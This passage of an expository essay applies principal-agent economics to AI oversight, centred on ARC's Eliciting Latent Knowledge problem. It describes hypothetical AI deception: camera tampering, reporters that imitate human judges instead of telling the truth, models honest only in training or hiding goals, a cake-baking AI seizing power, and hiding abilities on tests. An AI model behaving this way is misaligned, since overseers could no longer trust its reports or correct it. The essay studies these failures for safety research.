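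Rasmusen notes that the scheme is vulnerable to renegotiation, since after a disagreement both parties would prefer almost any deal to nothing. His example also has an equilibrium in which both lie. If the state is good but each expects the other to report "bad", each does better by reporting "bad" too, because she then gets 0.25 and he gets 0.22. Even so, Laffont and Martimort conclude that non-verifiability does not in general require economic distortions. Their conclusion does not help the owner of the dam, because she has no reading of her own to report to the court.

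In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix applies the scheme with non-verifiability to AI. He lists hidden knowledge, hidden action and non-verifiability as the ways private information can cause trouble between a principal and an agent. One of his examples of hidden knowledge is a mechanic who tells a car owner that several parts need replacing. The mechanic knows a fact about the car, so this version of the category is wide enough to include the gauge.

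LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines hidden information more narrowly, as abilities or characteristics of the agent that the principal cannot fully assess before contracting. The state of the car then no longer fits anywhere in the list, because it is not a characteristic of the mechanic or something he did, and the owner does not share his knowledge of it. LaCroix can still include it under what he calls the information axis, which covers how far people can observe, understand and verify what an AI system does. He separates this axis from whether the system has the right objective, and points out that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still fail if nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs. But the axis covers unseen actions as well as unseen facts, so it does not make hidden information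 a separate problem.

LaCroix also argues that the parties' goals need not conflict at all. In his 2022 example, the principal thinks of a number, and neither party is paid unless the agent guesses it. They share a goal and may still fail. But in this example the principal has the missing information. It is of little use for understanding an agent who knows more than his principal and shares her goals, since he could simply tell her.

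### Tian's model of AI agents

The economist Guoqiang Tian has written a model that gives each of these elements its own place. In Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, the designer of an AI agent is the principal, and each period runs as follows:

1. The state of the world takes some value that nobody observes directly. The agent learns its own type, which has four parts: the actions it can carry out, its objective, its beliefs about the state, and its "information capability", meaning how well it can observe the state.
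2. The agent reports its type. The designer's mechanism then decides which actions to permit and recommends an action for each thing the agent might go on to observe.
3. The agent receives a private signal about the state and chooses an action that it is both able and permitted to take.
4. A public outcome follows, which may or may not reveal the action.

If the dam operator were such an agent, its skill at reading gauges would be part of its type, and the reading would be its signal. The state affects both parties' payoffs, so the model covers common values.

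Tian separately treats partial verification, which limits the false claims that an agent can make about its type. For instance, a system can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it cannot fake an ability that it lacks. Partial verification concerns evidence that reaches a principal who does not yet know a fact, whereas non-verifiability in Laffont and Martimort's sense concerns what a court can establish once both parties know it.

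Even limited checks on false claims can make a large difference. Rasmusen describes an agent who has seen a number between 0 and 10 and wants the principal to think it is high. He may be vague or silent, but he cannot lie. If he says only that the number is at least 1, her first guess might be 5.5, the midpoint of what remains. But an agent who had seen more than 5.5 would have said something more informative, so the number must lie between 1 and 5.5, which lowers her guess to 3.25. The same reasoning keeps lowering her guess until it reaches 1, so he gains nothing by withholding the exact number. The argument fails if he can lie without punishment, or if he might not know the number.

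Tian finds that the three problems cause different losses. Private information earns the agent a rent, and partial verification adds a separate term to that rent. Hidden action generally restricts what behaviour the designer can bring about at all. Removing the private information does not in general restore the ideal outcome if actions remain hidden, and revealing the actions does not restore it if private information remains. Tian also finds no general ranking between the two, so either can cause the larger loss.

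These results support a slightly different separation from the one at issue here. The "hidden information" in Tian's comparison is a hidden type, because he calculates the rents by holding the agent's abilities, beliefs and information capability fixed and letting only its objective vary. He treats what the agent observes after reporting differently, because the mechanism does not require the agent to report it in that period. Instead, the mechanism gives the agent a plan, such as "fill if the gauge shows a sound wall, drain if it shows a crack", and must make following it worthwhile. Tian therefore distinguishes the gauge reading from the agent's type by when the agent observes it, but controls it through the same condition as a hidden action, much as Hart and Holmstrom's reduction would suggest.

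### Knowledge from before deployment

Timing clearly separates the human cases because a contract has a date. With an AI model, it is less clear what should count as signing, and much of what the model knows comes from its training. Suppose a company asks two AI models to review its payment software, which contains a library with a security flaw. The first learned of the flaw from a forum post in its training data, and the second discovers it while reading the code. Both tell the company that the software is safe. If deployment counts as signing, the first case is adverse selection and the second is moral hazard with hidden knowledge. Tian's model would also separate the cases, because it would treat what the first AI model learned from the forum post as part of its beliefs, which belong to its type, and what the second discovered as a signal. Yet the company lacks the same fact and faces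 the same danger in both cases.

Choosing a different start date for the contract does not help. If the contract begins when training begins, everything the model learns would count as hidden knowledge, but so would its goals, because it acquires both after that date. If a new contract begins with each task, whatever the model remembers from earlier tasks becomes part of its type. Rauba and colleagues' choice of public release is reasonable, but it is a convention, and choosing another date would change the classification.

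The practical benefit of late learning is also hard to apply to AI models. Games VII and VIII have the same incentive constraints and differ only in whether the agent can refuse after he knows the state. If a model can never refuse, its developer need not leave it any rent, regardless of when it learned the fact. If it can refuse a task at any point, or deliberately do it badly, Game VII applies even when the model learns the fact late. When the model learns the fact therefore matters only if it can turn down a deployment beforehand but must accept its terms afterwards. Tian includes a decision to participate when he works out the best mechanism, but the agent makes it after seeing its initial type. The argument also assumes that a developer has something to pay a model with.

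The argument from content does not depend on timing. The flaw is a fact about the software, however the model learned of it, and it changes what the software review is worth to the company. As with the sub-agent's corrupt backup, the company could know each model's preferences and actions and still not know about the flaw. A defender of the two-category view can include the flaw in each model's Harsanyi type, but the company would still not know what to test for.

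Timing still matters in one practical way, because it affects what an examination before release can find. The model that read the forum post already had the knowledge when its developer released it, so a sufficiently thorough examination might have found it. The other model had not yet read the code, so an examination before release could not have found what it later learned from it.

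## The view that hidden knowledge is the central problem in AI

Examining a model reveals what it knows only if the examiner can rely on its answers. A developer who suspects that a model has noticed a security flaw can ask it, but if she doesn't know whether the flaw exists, she can't tell whether the answer is honest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called this problem ELK, short for the title of their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They suspected that ELK might contain most of the real difficulty of alignment, because reliable answers about the world would also help protect people from a system's bad goals and bad actions.

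### The diamond in the vault

In one example, a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery protects a diamond from thieves. The overseer can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system works it for her. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the building carries them out. Its planner searches through many sequences for one whose forecast footage looks good. Human judges rate some of the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so that it can rate the rest for the planner.

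Some of the best-looking plans may be disastrous. A plan could let a thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or show the camera a picture of the diamond while someone carries the real one away. The judges would rate the footage as highly as footage of a diamond that was safe. The planner can come across such a plan just by searching widely enough, without any wish to deceive the judges.

More cameras would be harder to fool, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them. A more capable system might find plans that fool every sensor at once, and the overseer would have to keep buying equipment to check the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

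The developers would rather get the answer from the predictor. If a thief is going to put a picture in front of the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast the footage correctly. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, although the footage looks normal. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for the judges to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly when the judges are unsure.

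### Two reporters with the same score

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. One variable might stand for the voltage in a wire and another for the position of the diamond. The judges reason with a different Bayes net.

Training might produce a direct translator, which finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and puts their values into human terms. It might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the forecast footage and answers with what a person would conclude from them. Both give the same answers in training.

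| What happens | Footage | Judges' answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (in training) | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view (in training) | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond (in training) | Obvious photograph | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
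| A thief sends the camera a perfect false picture and takes the diamond (after training) | Diamond | "Still there" | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The developers would like to include the last row in training, but they can't label it correctly because the judges don't know that the picture is false. If they unknowingly include such a case with the wrong label, training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Suppose the judges label 1,000 videos and a false picture fools them in 10. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

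Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the feedback need not come from a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible under that feedback is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well.

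They also distinguish honesty from truthfulness, and ELK requires only honesty. A truthful answer is correct, whereas an honest one states what the model considers most probable. For example, a weather model that receives only temperature, rainfall and wind speed has to infer whether the sun was shining, so its honest answer can be wrong.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods are biased towards some models over others that score equally well, for instance because some kinds of computation are easier to learn. If those biases favour direct translators, ordinary training could work.

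### Proposing a method and looking for a failure

Christiano and colleagues look for such a preference through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the method might produce from it. The builder can object that the case makes no sense, but has to propose another method if the objection fails.

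A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. These conditions avoid disputes about borderline cases. For example, a predictor might forecast footage of a diamond because it has worked out that a thief will leave a copy. If the reporter then says that the original is still there, the answer is clearly a failure, even without a theory of knowledge.

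One proposal is to have a person operate the building, try to fool the judges, and then label the footage herself. She knows what she did, so she can label some tricks that the judges would miss. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. A judge thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the judge gives the same wrong answer, so training on the operator's labels should favour the direct translator.

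The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter finds weakness number 9 and gets full marks. But suppose the planner later finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. Checking every weakness a person could think of will not reveal the corruption, so the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

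Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute that a thief takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards. A direct translator can answer from the earlier step, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage. The builder therefore penalizes reporters that rely on later steps, and also limits how much computation reporters can do themselves, so that they can't repeat the predictor's work.

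This fails if the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. From then on, the judges are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may not yet have decided whether to take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be there or people will think so. It would answer "still there" before the thief had decided, and it could score better than an honest reporter that waited.

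None of these counterexamples shows what a real training run would produce. Christiano and colleagues accept this but still focus on the worst case. They argue that a method that works on today's models may fail soon after models surpass people, leaving little time to find another. They report that the optimists they spoke to expected either that ELK would be easy or that people could manage with weaker systems whose work they could check piece by piece.

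The more recent *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the method still depends on how the model generalizes to cases that nobody could check.

### How the vault fits the three asymmetries

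Christiano and colleagues don't use the economists' categories, but the parts of their system are easy to sort by them.

| Part | What its design or training favours | What the overseer can see | What she can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Accurate forecasts of footage | Every forecast | Whether the forecast footage reflects what is in the room |
| Planner | Footage that people rate highly | Every command in a plan | What the commands will do to the diamond |
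| Reporter | Answers that match the judges' labels | Every answer | Whether it translates or simulates |

The predictor has no goal that conflicts with the principal's, and it isn't shirking, because its forecasts are as good as it can make them. Economists' results about teams suggest that an agent without conflicting goals should tell the principal what he knows. But the predictor has no goal of helping her either, because its training rewards only its forecasts.

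The planner's goal conflicts with hers, since it seeks good footage and she wants a safe diamond. But this isn't a hidden type, because her own developers chose the goal and she knows exactly what it is. She can also read the whole plan before anyone carries it out. As in the case of the dam operator who sells gravel, the principal knows the agent's goals and sees its actions, but doesn't know whether those actions are good for her.

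The planner's bad goal results partly from the missing information. The developers wanted its goal to be keeping the diamond, but they can observe only the footage, so they based its goal on the footage instead. If they could reliably find out what would happen to the diamond under each plan, they could base the goal on that. This is one reason to think that hidden knowledge comes first and the wrong goal follows from it.

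A defender of the two-category view could reply that the reporter has a hidden type, because being a direct translator or a human simulator is a lasting feature that the overseer can't see. The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the problem any easier. The overseer could tell the two apart by testing them on a case where they disagree, but they disagree only where she would get the answer wrong. So she can't identify the reporter's type without already knowing the facts she wanted it to report.

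Scoring the reporter raises the same problem. If the judges can't tell two plans apart from the commands and footage, they give both the same label, even if only one leaves the diamond in place. A reward that depends only on those labels can't favour a reporter that tells the plans apart. Similarly, when the dam's owner paid the operator for his report alone, she could at best make him indifferent about what to report. If the judges make mistakes, the reporter is rewarded for agreeing with the judges anyway, like an employee whose bonus depends on agreeing with his boss.

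The vault differs from the dam because the judges see the same footage and commands as the predictor, whereas only the operator could see the dam's gauge. The judges lack only the conclusion that the predictor draws. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator everything it records, including measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that maps surfaces with laser pulses. The operator sees a cloud of points but can't work out an object's size and distance from it, as the drone can. Friedl and colleagues count a fact as latent if the person asking doesn't observe it, whether the AI system observes it or infers it. ELK therefore requires a wider notion of hidden information than Arrow's, which concerned an observation that only the agent had made.

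### Whether consequences reveal motives

If ELK were solved, the overseer would get honest answers and could reject any plan that loses the diamond, whatever the reason for the loss. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the larger claim with an AI system that developers train to bake delicious cakes, which people rate from 1 to 10. Once the system is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. An overseer who looked only at the forecast ratings would approve this plan, but she would reject it if she could also learn whether people would still be alive, safe and free to decide their own future.

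They think even such plain questions might be enough to guide a very capable system. People would only have to check that the system keeps them safe and leaves the harder decisions to wiser versions of themselves, rather than judge the distant future. The proposal is a sketch, and it assumes that people who make a long series of such choices will reach a good outcome, which nobody can guarantee with or without AI.

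Knowing the consequences doesn't always reveal the motive, though. Suppose the operator who sells gravel looks after a new dam each season and drains every one, and the owner learns at the end of each season whether the dam was sound. There is a 20 per cent chance that the first dam was cracked, in which case draining it was right and the operator looks honest. The chance that he still looks honest after two seasons is only 4 per cent. If he acts on his motive every time, the owner will soon see it from his record.

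But a patient operator could follow the gauge for years and start draining sound dams only when the price of gravel doubles. Until then, his record would be identical to an honest operator's, and the owner could know every consequence of his actions without learning why he took them. Christiano and colleagues recognise that a system trained with their method might still behave well in training because it was biding its time, and then act disastrously once in use. They hope the techniques that solve ELK would help here too, because in both cases developers need to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

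The overseer could also ask the model about the future, such as what the operator would do if the price doubled. With an accurate answer, she would know everything about his motive that matters to her. This works only if the model has already computed the answer. A predictor that forecasts the next hour of footage may contain a lot of information about the diamond but none about what the planner would do next year.

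Knowing the motive doesn't reveal the consequences either. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, makes this point in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). People often explain events by what someone wants. For example, a shop has food because competent employees want to keep the shelves full, and a customer doesn't need to know where they buy it. But if the only explanation for the footage is that a competent AI system wants the camera to show a diamond, the system might be guarding the diamond or tampering with the camera, since either would achieve that goal.

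Honest answers would therefore do a lot to protect the overseer from a particular bad plan, because she can reject it without knowing what produced it. They would help her less in deciding whether to trust the system with many later decisions, some of which it will make in situations neither of them has foreseen.

### When the model's concepts differ from ours

So far, the overseer has lacked only a fact, and she would understand at once if someone told her that the camera was showing a false picture. On a stronger version of the view, the model may represent the world in concepts she doesn't have, so there may be no ready-made answer to read out.

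Christiano and colleagues reached this problem by working through their own proposals. If the judges can't understand the transistor attack, other AI systems could help them learn more physics. But training may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them. A future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by one that could also explain to a biologist why they fold that way. The judges could then skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "thief", and the judges can use it to forecast footage but not to answer the question they care about.

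Christiano and colleagues call the search for a correspondence between the model's concepts and human ones ontology identification. Sometimes it should be easy. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is present at every point in space. The reporter can translate by checking each point until it finds the diamond, then looking up which of the three places contains that point. But the model's concepts may not be simply finer or coarser than human ones. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a messy mismatch, in which parts of the model's reasoning match nothing that a person would recognise as a concept.

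A large mismatch also makes the human simulator more likely. A human simulator has to model how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. A direct translator needs rules for turning the predictor's concepts into human ones, and those rules get longer as the concepts grow further apart. If training favours simple reporters, it might favour the translator when the concepts are close and the simulator when they are far apart.

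It can be unclear what an honest answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, and an AI system that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. "Yes" seems the better answer, because something in the room caused the pattern of illness that these people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had targeted people on the guest list instead, the answer should be "no". But the word fits the facts so loosely that neither answer is fully satisfactory.

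For this reason they set aside cases like miasma and concentrated on questions whose meaning is clear. This also limits how much the stronger view has to prove. The overseer has no concept for the property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory, but she only needs to know that the diamond is gone, which she could understand if the reporter told her. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK comes from the mismatch, and said it might be half or only a twentieth. Friedl and colleagues avoid the mismatch by assuming that the model and its developers share variables, so their theorem concerns only the gap in facts.

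### Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding

The economist Markus Brunnermeier reached a similar idea from finance. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a working outline for the August 2026 Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, distinguishes asymmetric information from what he calls asymmetric understanding. Two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates because one has better information, but both know what a rise is. With asymmetric understanding, one party has no concepts for interpreting how the other decides.

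His definition of understanding depends on the question. Someone understands a phenomenon, for a given question, if adding any further correct detail to her picture of the world would not change her answer. More formally, let *M* be her picture, *M*′ any correct and more detailed version of it, and *a*(*M*, *i*) the answer that *M* gives when someone intervenes in the world in way *i*. She understands if

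|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)| ≤ *ε*

for every more detailed version *M*′ and every intervention *i* that the question covers, where *ε* is the error she is willing to accept.

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't discover how it works until 1971. The discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition they already understood it well enough to prescribe it. Unlike aspirin, an AI agent might change its behaviour in response to what people believe about it.

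Understanding is asymmetric if one party understands how the other will respond, while even the other's best picture of the first leads her to misread it systematically. Brunnermeier thinks AI agents could gain this advantage because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while people can't read what the agents have learned. The human simulator would need the same advantage, since it works by predicting what people will conclude.

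His main example comes from the second game of Go between AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win. The experts couldn't tell that the move was good even though none of the three usual asymmetries was present. Everyone knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, everyone saw the move, and the whole state of the world was on the board.

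Brunnermeier says that an AI agent hides its decision rule from its principal, rather than its type or its action. Developers can inspect every number in a neural network and record every step of its computation, but they can't understand the rule it follows. A defender of the two-category view might object that the rule is a hidden type because it is a lasting feature of the agent, but being unable to understand a rule is a different problem from being unable to observe it.

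Brunnermeier's definition of understanding doesn't by itself distinguish a gap in concepts from a gap in facts. The vault's overseer believes that the diamond is there if the camera shows it. As long as thieves can only break in and grab the diamond, details about the camera's wiring wouldn't change her answer. Once a plan may interfere with the wiring, those details can reverse her answer, so she no longer understands in Brunnermeier's sense. But she knows what a wire is and needs no new concept to see her mistake. To get a gap in concepts, Brunnermeier has to add the condition that nobody has an adequate translation of the agent's decision rule.

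The Go example also suggests that such a gap can close. Brunnermeier points out that once commentators had worked out the reasoning behind the move, a translation existed and the asymmetry disappeared. This fits badly with his opening claim that people may be unable to interpret an AI agent's decisions "even in principle". He also notes that researchers have found some recognisable features inside large models. Christiano and colleagues took a similar position in 2021. They could recognise some of the structure inside language models but not most of it, and thought the models might mostly be using human concepts that nobody had yet identified.

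A partial translation might be enough if it covers the right concepts. The overseer needs the concept that corresponds to "the diamond is in the room", and she could do without thousands of others. But a translation of that concept has no clear test when the camera feed is misleading, whereas AlphaGo's move could be judged by the fact that AlphaGo won the game. A translation that looks good and works in all other cases may be the human simulator.

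Brunnermeier's policy proposals include keeping some markets separate from AI traders and giving central banks simpler rules. He describes the proposals as speculative, and they are meant to prepare for an adverse scenario rather than to forecast one. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

### ARC's work since the report

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still treats the 2021 report as the statement of its agenda, but its approach has changed. In June 2026, its home page called "formal mechanistic explanations" of neural networks its most promising approach. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour by analysing its computation, rather than by running it many times and observing the results. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC wants such explanations to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond really stays in the vault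 from forecasts in which someone tampers with the camera.

Matolcsi says people would not be able to read these explanations. Other programs would use them, for example to check whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reason. If that worked, the overseer could learn that something was wrong with the footage without anyone translating the model's concepts into hers.

He doubts that it will work, partly because it is unclear where a model's knowledge ends. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. An explanation of its behaviour that includes gravity is better physics, but it describes something the model doesn't know. Searching for such explanations could also use far more computing power than training the model did. The search should therefore stop at what the model knows, but Matolcsi worried that this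 idea might not make sense and might rely on treating the model too much like a person. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the difficulty by discussing only cases in which the model's knowledge is obvious, but a working method would also have to handle cases in which it isn't.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC, apparently Paul Christiano, replied beneath Matolcsi's post that the plan had become more definite. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to leave a fact unexplained only when it comes from data about the outside world. A language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" has learned such a fact. "The model always behaves nicely when asked" would not qualify, because it is far too complicated to be a simple fact about the data. He agreed that this makes the plan more ambitious, but thought it would show sooner whether the plan can succeed.

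In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as executive director, he gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The 2021 and 2026 estimates concern different things, so they don't show that he has become more pessimistic about ELK. He also gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and described ARC's work as a backup plan in case they do. On those odds, a worst-case solution to ELK would be a valuable backup, but alignment may well not depend on it.

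The post also puts more weight on models' goals than the 2021 report did. Christiano's main worry in 2026 is that training will produce models that seek reward and avoid getting caught, or models that hide long-term goals of their own. His example of what a mechanistic explanation might reveal is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such a model would be choosing when to be honest, while the predictor in the vault had no reason to hide anything.

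## The view that concealment follows from goals or from what is rewarded

The last of the four views holds that private knowledge does harm only when the agent benefits from keeping it private. For example, a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training must gain something by lying at other times. On this view, the root problem is either a goal that the principal has overlooked or a reward that she has designed badly. The dam example seems to support this. The operator who shares the owner's goals and the one who rents out boats are each the only person who can read the gauge, but the owner loses nothing when the operator shares her goals.

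### How much a biased adviser reveals

Sobel and Crawford's model can be used to calculate how much information an agent will withhold for a given conflict of goals. Rasmusen solves it with numbers that fit a slightly different version of the dam example. The best water level is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres, and only the operator can read it off the gauge. He sends the owner a message, and she sets the level. Her loss is the square of the difference between the level she sets and the best level. His loss is the square of the difference between the level she sets and a level one metre above the best, because his boats do better in deeper water.

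The owner knows about the extra metre, but she can't correct for it by subtracting 1 from whatever he reports. If he expects her to subtract 1, he will add 2 to the reading, and if he expects her to subtract 2, he will add 3, so she can't rely on any exact figure. Rasmusen calls such messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't in itself lower the sender's payoff, the receiver can't commit in advance to a response, and nobody punishes a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models that follow Sobel and Crawford and models in which the agent may withhold information but can't lie.

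The operator can still say something rough. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at a reading of *x*. When the owner hears "low", she does best to choose the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. When she hears "high", she chooses (10 + *x*)/2. At a reading of exactly *x* the operator must be indifferent between the two messages, so the level he wants, *x* + 1, has to lie halfway between her two levels:

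(*x* + 1) − *x*/2 = (10 + *x*)/2 − (*x* + 1).

This gives *x* = 3. "Low" covers readings from 0 to 3 and leads her to set 1.5 metres, while "high" covers readings from 3 to 10 and leads her to set 6.5. A split at 5 would tell her more, but the operator wouldn't stick to it. She would set 2.5 metres for "low" and 7.5 for "high", so an operator with a reading of 4.5, who wants 5.5, would say "high" because 7.5 is closer.

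When the best level could be anywhere in a range of length *L*, the owner's average squared error is *L*²/12. She hears "low" 30 per cent of the time, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 9/12 + 0.7 × 49/12, or about 3.1. With no message, she would set 5 metres every time, and her expected loss would be 100/12, or about 8.3. With an exact and honest report, she would lose nothing.

A smaller bias leaves room for more messages. The operator must be indifferent between the two messages at each boundary, which makes each range longer than the one below it by four times his bias. With a bias of 1, the two ranges are 3 and 7 metres long. Three ranges would need more than 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 metres, and there are only 10. With a bias of 0.1, each range is 0.4 metres longer than the last. Seven ranges fit, since the extra lengths add up to 8.4 metres, but eight would need more than 11.2. With a bias of 2.5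 or more, only one range fits, so she learns nothing from the message.

| Operator's bias (metres) | Most messages he can use | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.3 |

The owner is equally ignorant of the gauge in every row, so the difference between losing nothing and losing 8.3 comes only from the bias. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

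The model only partly supports this view. The owner knows the operator's bias exactly, so his goal isn't hidden, yet she still loses 3.1. The bias wouldn't hurt her if she could read the gauge herself. Even if she let him control the sluice and choose the level, he would overshoot by at most a metre, and she would lose no more than 1. The larger loss arises because he has to report the reading to her, and she has reason to doubt him.

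The operator also does worse on average by concealing what he saw than he would if he could bind himself to report it exactly. With a binding commitment, the level would always be 1 metre below what he wanted, a loss of 1. With only "low" and "high" available, his expected loss is about 4.1. Sobel and Crawford proved that, before the sender observes anything, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. Before he looks at the gauge, the operator would gladly promise to be honest, but once he has looked he would break the promise.

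The original operator gains 3 whenever the reservoir is full, and so always reports "sound". This is a harder case than a biased adviser, who at least wants a higher level after a higher reading. A better gauge or a richer vocabulary would not change the operator's report, but a 4 per cent share of the owner's result did.

A narrow conflict of interest can also distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent who recommends one of several projects to his principal. He shares her preferences among the projects but ignores the value to her of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, he leans towards projects that will look better to her once recommended, even if another project would be better for both him and her. Even the best scheme she could design without payments would produce this bias.

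### Workers who report what the boss thinks

An agent with no stake in the facts can acquire one from the way his principal pays him. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when firms have no objective measure of a worker's performance and rely on a supervisor's judgement, workers have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. A worker can form a good estimate by working hard, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, she can only reward him for coming close to her estimate. This encourages him to work, since two estimates of the same number tend to agree, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks.

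The dam example can illustrate both effects. The gauge is back at the bottom of its shaft, the climb costs the operator 1, and he has no boats. The owner must settle his pay before anyone learns whether the wall will hold. She has looked at the wall from outside and judged whether it is sound or cracked, and her judgement is right 70 per cent of the time in either case. She doesn't tell the operator her judgement, but promises him a bonus if his report agrees with it.

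If he climbs and reports the reading, he earns the bonus 70 per cent of the time. If he stays upstairs and says "sound", he earns it 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The difference of 8 percentage points makes the climb worthwhile once the bonus exceeds 12.5. She can recover most of the bonus by lowering his fixed wage, provided he can afford the seasons when he doesn't earn it. She then gets truthful readings even though she can't check any of them.

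Suppose he overhears her telling a neighbour what she thinks of the wall. He can repeat her opinion, collect the bonus every time and skip the climb. His report then gives her only her own impression, which isn't reliable enough to act on. When the wall looks sound to her, the chance of a crack is still 0.06/0.62, or about 9.7 per cent, slightly more than the 1 in 11 (about 9.1 per cent) at which filling stops being worth the risk. If she recognises what he is doing, she drains the reservoir every season and gets 0. If she mistakes his reports for gauge readings, she fills it whenever he says "sound" and loses 0.4 a season on average.

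Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, because a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to flatter. The firm then gets honest reports, but the worker has less reason to work hard. He also expected firms with this problem to centralise more decisions.

The human simulator repeats the judges' opinions much as this operator repeats the owner's. The boss in Prendergast's model can guard against this by hiding her opinion until the worker has reported, as noted on Overcoming Bias. Developers who train a reporter on the judges' labels lack this defence, because the labels are the judges' opinions, and a large enough set of them shows how the judges think.

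Overcoming Bias also doubts that the model describes real offices. A boss who followed its logic would keep her views to herself and stop her staff from comparing notes, but bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views plain. The blog's explanation is that such a boss has her own boss, who will judge her by how much her staff agree with her.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a firm can get both hard work and honest reports from an optimal contract, which they call an integrity contract. If they are right, yes-men result from bad pay schemes, much as the view would predict. But once the dam's operator knows the owner's impression for certain, no contract that depends only on his report and her impression can make the climb to the gauge worthwhile. He knows before he climbs what each report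 will earn him, and the gauge reading can't change that.

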